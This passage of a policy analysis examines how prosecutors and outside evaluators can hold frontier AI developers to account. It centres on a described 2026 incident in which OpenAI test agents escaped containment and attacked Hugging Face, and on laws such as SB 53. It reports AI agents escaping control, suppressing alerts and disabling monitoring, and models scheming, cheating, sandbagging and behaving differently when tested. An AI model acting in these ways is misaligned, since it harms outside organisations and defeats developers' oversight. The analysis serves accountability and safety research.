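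Other developers have disclosed similar incidents. But if the problem is common, OpenAI had more reason to expect it, which helps Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI has a better defence in its technical report, where it blames the attack on a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. However, the same report contains the warnings from May, June and early July, which are among the strongest evidence against the company.

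### Penalties and court orders

Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant that the court finds responsible. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 for one defendant or $400,000 for both. The larger total is about the value of the free credits that METR's researchers used in their short investigation. Either penalty would give a company of OpenAI's size little reason to change how it tests models.

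The total depends heavily on what the court counts as a single violation. The table's counts of agents and hostile actions come from METR and Hugging Face, and the figure of a million people misled is hypothetical.

| One violation is... | Number of violations | Total for one defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The whole attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss of control alleged | 80 | $200,000 |
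| Each agent that joined the attack | about 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each hostile action that Hugging Face counted | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| Each person whom OpenAI misled | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

Counting each agent or action as a violation would be hard to justify, because the law applies to OpenAI's business practices and the company did not choose each step its agents took. Counting each person it misled makes more sense in a deception case and could produce a very large penalty. But that penalty would depend on how many people had seen OpenAI's promises, and only loosely on how dangerous its tests were. A developer that ran equally reckless tests but said nothing about them might owe far less.

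Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, and to repay money that people and organisations lost as a result. Profits may be hard to identify because OpenAI never sold the model behind most of the attack.

An injunction could matter more than the money because it could require OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors its agents during tests, and the company would risk further punishment if it disobeyed. OpenAI has already announced improvements, including additional independent layers of security, closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning and a centralised process for responding to incidents. It could later weaken or abandon these unless a court made them binding.

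However, the court would have to decide which precautions are adequate, and somebody would have to check that OpenAI was following them. An injunction of this kind would turn a lawsuit about past harm into continuing supervision of OpenAI's tests, and it would not bind other developers.

### Speed and sources of evidence

The attorneys general used laws that long predate frontier AI to act on conduct that came before any release, but they were too late to contain this attack. OpenAI stopped running the research model on 25 July, nine days before the states sent their first letter. California sued 118 days after the company's public disclosure, and almost six months after OpenAI's staff first saw an agent getting onto the internet without permission.

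Prosecutors also depended heavily on OpenAI for their facts. Alabama's subpoena defines the incident partly by reference to the company's blog post. But the truth could have come out without OpenAI's candour, because Hugging Face had a lead of its own. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, OpenAI learned that the address of one of its systems had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

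California's investigation added information, because OpenAI told Bonta's office that there had been more than 80 incidents. Hugging Face investigated its own incident in public, but no outside company did the same for most of the others. If Bonta's account of the subpoenas is right, his office still doesn't know what happened in many of them.

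## What can prosecutors do, and what limits them?

If OpenAI withholds details of those incidents, Bonta can ask a judge to order the company to hand them over. An evaluator who works at a company by invitation can't do that. Prosecutors' other tools are harder to assess, because most come from laws that long predate frontier AI, and the few laws written for AI are new and narrow.

### Getting the evidence

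An investigation may begin with a letter asking the company to keep its records, like the one that 15 states sent to OpenAI in August 2026. Such a letter is not a court order, but American civil law generally requires a company to keep relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, and a company that has received the letter would struggle to claim that it didn't foresee one. If it deletes records anyway, a judge may penalise it, in some cases by telling the jury to assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. A prosecutor who fears that records are about to disappear can also ask a court to order the company to preserve them.

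Attorneys general can usually issue subpoenas before they sue, while they are investigating whether anyone broke the law. A company can object, for instance because a request is too broad or covers confidential advice from its lawyers, and a judge then decides. Once a suit is under way, each side can also question the other's witnesses under oath.

Prosecutors can use these powers to obtain material that invited researchers may never see. A court could order OpenAI to produce records of the earlier training incidents, which METR's report did not cover. It could probably also order the company to produce much of the material from its internal inquiry, although OpenAI might be able to withhold documents that its lawyers prepared.

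The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using similar powers. It confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The investigation is civil and relies on the FTC's existing authority over unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said it could lead to significant costs and changes in how its models are designed, so an investigation may affect a company's conduct before anyone files a suit.

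### Suing under general laws

Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and the law of public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI. The state filed the civil suit on 1 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The suit concerns ChatGPT, which has millions of users in Florida. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable despite knowing its dangers, and that the chatbot aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and left children addicted. The state wants the court to forbid the practices and end the danger.

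Much of the evidence in Florida's complaint was already public, including advertisements, social media posts, press reports and published research. One advertising campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, for example by diagnosing crop problems, and the state objects that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. Prosecutors could collect all this without access to OpenAI's records. They would find much less evidence about a model that a company is still testing, because it has no advertisements or customers.

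Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The attorney general's lawyers allege that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and approved the conduct at issue. A penalty too small to affect a company could be serious for an individual, so a few successful claims might make executives more careful. But the state will have to connect Altman to particular decisions, and it has yet to prove any of its allegations.

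Deception claims are easier to prove because a state usually has to show only that a practice was likely to mislead people, and does not have to trace a loss to each customer. Public nuisance claims are less predictable because courts disagree about how far the law extends. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products. OpenAI could make a similar argument about ChatGPT in Florida, but it would have more trouble doing so in California, where the alleged nuisance is the way it ran its tests.

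General laws, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, are also harder to override because they apply to every industry. A draft federal bill would override, for three years, only state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). SB 53 also leaves these general laws in place, because its duties add to those a company already has. White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that when Bonta endorsed several new AI bills in December, he insisted that existing laws apply to AI companies and that his office was enforcing them.

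### The frontier AI statutes

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, when her office also announced the law's penalties. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

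| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who may bring a civil suit for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Grounds | Missing documents or incident reports, false statements, breaking the company's own safety framework | Missing reports, false statements | Violations of the Act |
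| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is the source for the staggered Illinois dates. Illinois developers must send incident reports to both the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California developers send theirs to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them on to other agencies. A prosecutor in Illinois should therefore learn of an incident sooner than one in California.

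These laws let an attorney general act before anyone gets hurt. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework owes a penalty even if the lapse did no damage. The same goes for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law excuses such a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a company could still be liable for a statement it sincerely but unreasonably believed.

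SB 53 provides only for a fine when a developer breaks its safety duties. To get an injunction, the attorney general must use another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law that Bonta is using against OpenAI. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but SB 53's penalty clause covers only large ones, with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded laboratory that had trained a very capable model but sold little would have to report incidents, but could not be fined under that clause for failing to do so.

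Victims cannot sue for penalties under SB 53. Illinois's law does not allow private suits either, as Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* notes. If the attorney general is too busy or unwilling to act, nobody else can enforce the main safety duties. Injured people can still sue for damages under ordinary tort law, and SB 53 lets employees go to court if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

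### A proposal for criminal liability

All the suits and penalties described so far are civil. On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers opened their new session with AI bills that would, among other things, make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

Who could be convicted of such a crime depends on the state of mind that prosecutors must prove. In the Hugging Face attack, nobody has suggested that OpenAI's managers wanted their agents to escape, so a crime of intent would not apply. A crime of recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, would depend on what staff understood in late June, when they let the test continue after a security alert. Under a negligence standard, prosecutors would need to show only that a careful developer would have stopped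 the test. If the law required no guilty state of mind, even a developer that had taken every known precaution could be convicted.

Recklessness seems the most sensible of these standards for a crime punishable by prison. Experts still disagree about how to contain AI agents, and a negligence standard might punish engineers for failing to foresee something that few of their colleagues foresaw. But recklessness is hard to prove against a large company, where the person who saw the warning may not be the one who decided to carry on.

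Criminal cases can also hinder civil ones. An American company cannot withhold documents on the grounds that they might incriminate it, but its employees can refuse to testify against themselves. So the engineers whom a civil investigator most needs to question might refuse to answer if they fear prosecution.

### Incidents below the threshold

SB 53 is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The model must also do one of the things on a list:

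- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The threshold matters most for incident reports. The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident, and the Hugging Face attack appears to fall outside three of them. Two of these, loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The agents carried out a cyberattack without much human oversight, but the damage disclosed so far, mainly stolen credentials and private code, seems far below $1 billion.

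The fourth kind, which is less clear-cut, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. The definition excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so the exclusion arguably doesn't cover deceiving OpenAI. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived the company as well as escaping from it, and that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which seems closer to this definition than the Hugging Face attack.

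Legislators chose these limits. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that restricted some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. A threshold of actual injury excludes most near misses, which are the best warning a regulator is likely to get. There is still a reasonable case for a high threshold, because a state office that receives a report every time an agent opens a forbidden website may overlook a serious incident. Lost Coast Outpost reports that AB 1 would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk to one death or serious injury and make companies disclose loss-of-control incidents like those of the past year.

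Prosecutors do not have to wait for that change. The Unfair Competition Law does not require a minimum number of deaths, and Bonta could sue without settling whether OpenAI should have filed a report. SB 53 may give him another way to act. It requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. If a company broke a specific promise in that part of its framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty even if the resulting incident was not reportable.

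This route does little about incidents that stay secret, though, because somebody has to become suspicious before a subpoena is issued. With a reporting duty, officials learn about things they did not know to ask for.

### Records that nobody has to keep

Investigators may have little to examine even when a company reports an incident. A report under SB 53 needs to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, all of which could fit in a paragraph. LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep.

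SB 53 contains one retention rule. If a developer redacts a document it has to publish, it must keep the full version for five years. That would help an attorney general who suspected a company of hiding something in its safety framework. The rule does not cover the records that would show how an incident happened, such as logs of an agent's actions, its written reasoning, and the alerts and messages that staff received and sent. METR's researchers could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had kept such records for them to study.

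The general duty to keep evidence for a foreseeable lawsuit fills part of this gap. OpenAI almost certainly knew that lawsuits were possible once it learned that its agents had broken into another company. But the duty is weakest for early warnings, which staff may not recognise as important. The states' letter reached OpenAI 69 days after its staff first saw an agent access the internet without permission. A company that routinely deleted its logs after 30 days might have lost the records of such a warning before anyone had reason to save them.

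A developer might also decide that an incident was not reportable and later delete the logs, and then nobody could check that decision. A law could prevent this by making companies keep records of their agents' actions for a fixed period, whether or not they thought anything had gone wrong. The period would need to be limited because the logs of thousands of agents would take up a lot of storage and could contain customers' private data. Illinois has taken a smaller step. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on retaining the results of the state's compulsory audits.

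### Proving cause and knowledge

Prosecutors who have the records must still connect the harm to something the company did. California made this slightly easier with a 2025 law, AB 316. Metaverse Law explains that a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore couldn't defeat a civil claim for damage in California just by pointing out that its agents attacked Hugging Face on their own.

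AB 316 removes a defense, but the plaintiff must still prove the case. To have OpenAI held responsible for a shooting, Florida may have to show that ChatGPT made a difference, and a jury might conclude that the gunman would have acted anyway. The state's misleading advertising claim is easier to prove because it depends mostly on what OpenAI told the public and how ChatGPT performed. But a court that finds a company exaggerated its product's safety might order the company to change its claims without requiring changes to the product.

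It can be harder for prosecutors to prove what a company knew than to prove what caused the harm, especially when thousands of people work on fast-moving projects. SB 53 may be more useful here than its fines alone would make it. Large developers must have a process for employees who handle the most serious risks to raise concerns anonymously. The company must share those concerns with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director the employee accuses of wrongdoing. An attorney general could later demand these reports as a dated record of what the leadership knew.

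The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it. An engineer who noticed something alarming while training a model might have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law. Employees may also say less in writing once they realise their words could become evidence.

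### Staff, time and money

Few lawyers can read an agent's logs and tell whether a containment system was badly designed. Prosecutors can hire outside experts, as they do in medical and financial cases, but an office that depends entirely on hired experts may not know what to ask them. A California bill, SB 69, would have required the attorney general to build AI expertise within the office, but it stalled in committee in August 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69*. States can share the cost of experts by investigating together. In Illinois, the legislature's amendments to SB 315 required large developers to pay fees towards the cost of administering and enforcing the law, Freeman Mathis & Gary report.

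Lawsuits are also slow. A contested case may take years to reach a verdict and then go to appeal, while developers release new models every few months. The court might end up ruling on precautions that nobody uses any more.

A judge can act sooner by granting a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. The state would have to persuade the judge that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause more harm than the order would. That standard is reasonable for a clear danger, such as a company that keeps running a test from which agents have repeatedly escaped, but it works less well if the danger is disputed and the company holds most of the evidence. Bonta evidently thinks lawsuits need help from new laws. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), he supports SB 27 as a way to address the problems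 behind his suit. The bill would let the Office of Emergency Services limit some frontier research and delay the internal use of new models.

The fines in the new statutes are small for the companies they cover. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Suppose a developer promised in its safety framework to take a precaution that costs $50 million a year, and then quietly dropped it. Even if the attorney general were certain to find out and win, the court would have to count 50 violations at the maximum penalty to cancel one year's saving. If the company had only a one in four chance of being caught, the court would have to count 200 violations for the expected fine to equal that saving.

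But besides any fine, a company facing a case usually has to pay lawyers, hand over embarrassing documents and explain itself to customers and investors. Penalties under general consumer laws can be far larger than fines under SB 53. An injunction could also force the company to spend the $50 million it had tried to save, which no fine under SB 53 can do directly.

One case may also change how other companies behave. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models throughout the country. An order about testing could similarly have a nationwide effect, since OpenAI would have little reason to build a secure test environment for California and a weaker one for Nevada. If a judge ruled that a type of containment was inadequate, other developers that kept using it would find it hard to claim later that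 they had not known the risk. A settlement would give other developers less guidance, because companies that settle often admit no wrongdoing and the judge may never decide which precautions the law required.

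## What can outside evaluators find before release?

An independent evaluator, unlike a prosecutor, can look for dangers before anyone suspects them, if the developer grants access. The findings depend on how much the developer reveals and how good the tests are.

### How an evaluation works

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model would make it easier to break into company networks. That question is too vague to test, so the evaluator and the developer first agree on a narrower one, such as whether the model can get into a simulated network without human help. They should also agree in advance what result would count as dangerous. Otherwise the developer can decide after seeing the score that it is acceptable.

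The evaluator then needs the model itself, usually through a connection to a copy on the developer's servers. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the version evaluators receive may differ too much from the one customers eventually get.

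The next step, called elicitation, is to get the model to perform as well as it can. The evaluator might give it hacking tools, reword the instructions, allow many attempts at each task, or write software that helps it keep track of a long task. A determined criminal would do the same, so an evaluator who skips this step will probably underestimate the danger.

The evaluator then runs each task several times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and reads some of the transcripts, because the score alone may not reveal cheating or a broken tool. The evaluator compares the results with the agreed threshold and reports to the developer and, if the contract allows, to the government or the public. A score just under the threshold isn't very reassuring if attackers will have much more time with the model than the evaluator had.

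In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran tests of this kind on Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access and its usual safeguards against hacking were off, which was normal in AISI's hacking tests at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

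AISI set out to measure how well the model could hack, and also learned how far the model would stray from its task. But the testing harmed outsiders, and AISI no longer turns on internet access by default.

### What each kind of access reveals

Most evaluators get black-box access, which lets them send the model questions and read its answers but not look inside it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and others argued that this was not enough, because black-box methods had proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger). Two years later, Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, reported that evaluators still had inconsistent access to models and limited information about them, much of it impossible to verify.

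The access an evaluator needs depends on the question.

| Question | Access needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can an ordinary customer get dangerous help? | The finished product | The safeguards are part of what the evaluator is testing |
| What could the model do if someone defeated its safeguards? | A version without refusals or filters | A refusal can hide an ability |
| Did the model fail because the task was too hard? | Its written reasoning | The reasoning may show that it refused, cheated or held back |
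| Does the model have hidden behaviours? | Its internal workings, or permission to retrain it | The evaluator may never hit on the prompt that triggers them |
| What dangerous material has the model learned? | Records of its training data | They show the evaluator where to aim the tests |
| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | Internal documents and staff interviews | Testing the model cannot answer this |

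Grey-box access gives the evaluator a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word as it produces text. Suppose a model would give one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. With black-box access, the evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator could calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear, but only if they had already thought of it.

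Charnock and colleagues also count some retraining as grey-box access. By training the model a little further on chosen examples, an evaluator can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts miss, and so better estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities.

White-box access lets evaluators read and alter the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviour that evaluators had missed when they only questioned the model. White-box access also carries the greatest risk of leaks, although they think companies can reduce that risk by keeping the model on their own servers.

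They combine access to the model with information about it to define three levels:

| Level | Model access | Examples of information | What it offers | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | The standing instructions given to the model; a list of its safeguards | Basic assurance | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | The company's test methods; measurements of how well its filters work | Better-targeted tests | A significant jump in capabilities |
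| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports; a detailed breakdown of the training data | Probably the most accurate assessment | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

If a release should depend on an outside evaluation only when the evaluator has AL3 access, as in the last entry, a licensing regulator that relied on black-box tests would base its most important decisions on the weakest evidence.

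What outside evaluators can find also depends on how much time they have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. More access doesn't make up for too little time, because an evaluator will struggle to use hundreds of pages of internal records in a week.

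### Auditing the whole company

An evaluator with full access to a model could still know little about the company running it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want auditors to examine a developer's computer systems, hardware and management together, including how it uses models it never releases. Such an audit could have covered how OpenAI handled the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack, which testing the model would not have revealed.

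Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor has to take on trust. AAL-1, which they recommend as a baseline for frontier AI, matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more confidential material, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company.

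AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Even a careful audit today therefore depends to some extent on the company's honesty.

Brundage and colleagues also think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies constantly adjust their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a larger market for audits. But Brundage and colleagues recommend outside supervision of the auditors, including a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

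### What outside evaluators have found

When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning. METR used another AI system to review that reasoning, which turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not deliberately underperforming, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR could not have got that information by testing the model, but it had to trust OpenAI to answer truthfully.

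Outsiders can test a company's defences too. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

A company can discover problems while preparing material for outside evaluators. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

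All four incidents happened in test environments that the same outside partner had built. The partner's environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Bringing in outsiders to find risks can therefore also create new ones.

AISI's findings also contributed to changes at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in its system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety. AISI added evidence of how much those faults could matter outside a laboratory.

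### Has an outside finding stopped a release?

The clearest public case dates from 2025. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming that it advised against releasing that version, even internally. Apollo's advice had no legal force. Anthropic kept working on the model and released a later version to customers after concluding that it had largely fixed the problem.

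Other findings have come too late to affect a release. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in it that could have let an attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but users had been exposed until then.

The best-known delays followed companies' own discoveries. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and hacking (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). Later that month, according to X-Risk Daily, OpenAI slowed its development of new models in response to the Hugging Face attack and delayed a release for a safety review.

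Outsiders may have influenced more releases than the public knows about, since a company can fix a fault and never mention who found it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page report on the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July. These included Mythos 5 and a more capable model, called Model 2, that was used only inside the company. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, where Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be "low". Anthropic's previous report had judged it "very low", as the security blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

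Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could conceal, and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to notice. Even if they did have one, it thought safeguards such as monitoring were somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They had the internal version of the report, including material that Anthropic had removed from the public version, but no other evidence from the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

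Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The report is weak evidence of safety if it would have read much the same for a dangerous model.

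The confidential material made the reviewers more worried, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders see internal documents, although it comes from a single review.

Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities does not last long. METR measures ability partly by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would have nearly doubled between 15 July, the date the report covered, and the day the review appeared.

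METR had reached a similar split verdict in a review published in May 2026. It examined Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the claim based on Anthropic's report alone, but it accepted the claim because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model.

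### Closer access and its limits

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff now had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on an extensive private collection of Anthropic's data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A warning threshold is supposed to give a company time to prepare, so a disagreement about whether a model has reached it matters even when both sides think the model is safe for now.

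The public saw much less than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps, but readers had to trust its judgement on evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

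Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks outsiders should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify properly, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She concludes that evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence, which other scientists could use to check both the evaluators' reasoning and the company's. If she is right, a law that only required auditors to confirm a company's safety claims would achieve little until companies made claims precise enough to test.

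### Why a clean result is weak evidence

An evaluator who sees a model break into a network has proof that it can, but if the model fails, the cause may be something other than a lack of ability.

The value of a clean result depends on how reliably the test detects dangerous abilities. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and uses a test that never raises a false alarm but would detect the ability only 60% of the time. A clean result lowers the chance to about 4%. If the test would detect the ability 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. In practice, evaluators rarely know how good their test is, because they'd have to know how many dangerous abilities it had missed.

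Any test also covers only a small part of what a model will do in use. Even if all 43 of AISI's runs had gone well, AISI could have been 95% confident only that the model misbehaved in fewer than about 7% of runs of that task. A model that does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without doing it, but would do it about ten times in a million tasks for customers. These estimates assume that the tests resemble real use.

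A clean result also depends on how well the evaluator drew out the model's abilities. A model that failed a test may later succeed if somebody finds a better prompt. Evaluators with only a few days are especially likely to miss such abilities.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same concern led METR, in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, to doubt that the company's tests were sensitive enough to detect misalignment. This was METR's main disagreement with the report. More test runs don't solve the problem if the model recognises all of them.

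Evaluators are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Once a model passes nearly everything in a test, the test can no longer measure how capable it is. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached that point by August, according to ai.rud.is. METR has built harder tasks, and the best public models now succeed about half the time on some that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. To find out how difficult such a task is, METR may need skilled people to attempt it, and each attempt could take most of a working week. An evaluator with a week of access would have to prepare the tasks and estimate their difficulty before the model arrived, without knowing how capable it would be.

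## Which laws and agreements give outsiders access?

Developers mostly decide whether an evaluator gets access to a model and for how long. No American or European law requires a frontier developer to get an outsider's approval before release. China comes close to requiring approval, but its officials focus more on what a chatbot says than on what a model could do.

Seven arrangements matter most. Three rest on legislation: the European Union's AI Act, China's rules for public AI services, and Illinois's SB 315, whose audits begin in 2028. Three are voluntary: the UK AI Security Institute's arrangements with developers, CAISI's agreements with five American companies, and a testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026. The seventh is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed in July 2026. It would make outside assessment compulsory across the United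 States.

| Arrangement | Who evaluates | When | Compulsory? | Can anyone delay or block release? | Are results published? | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
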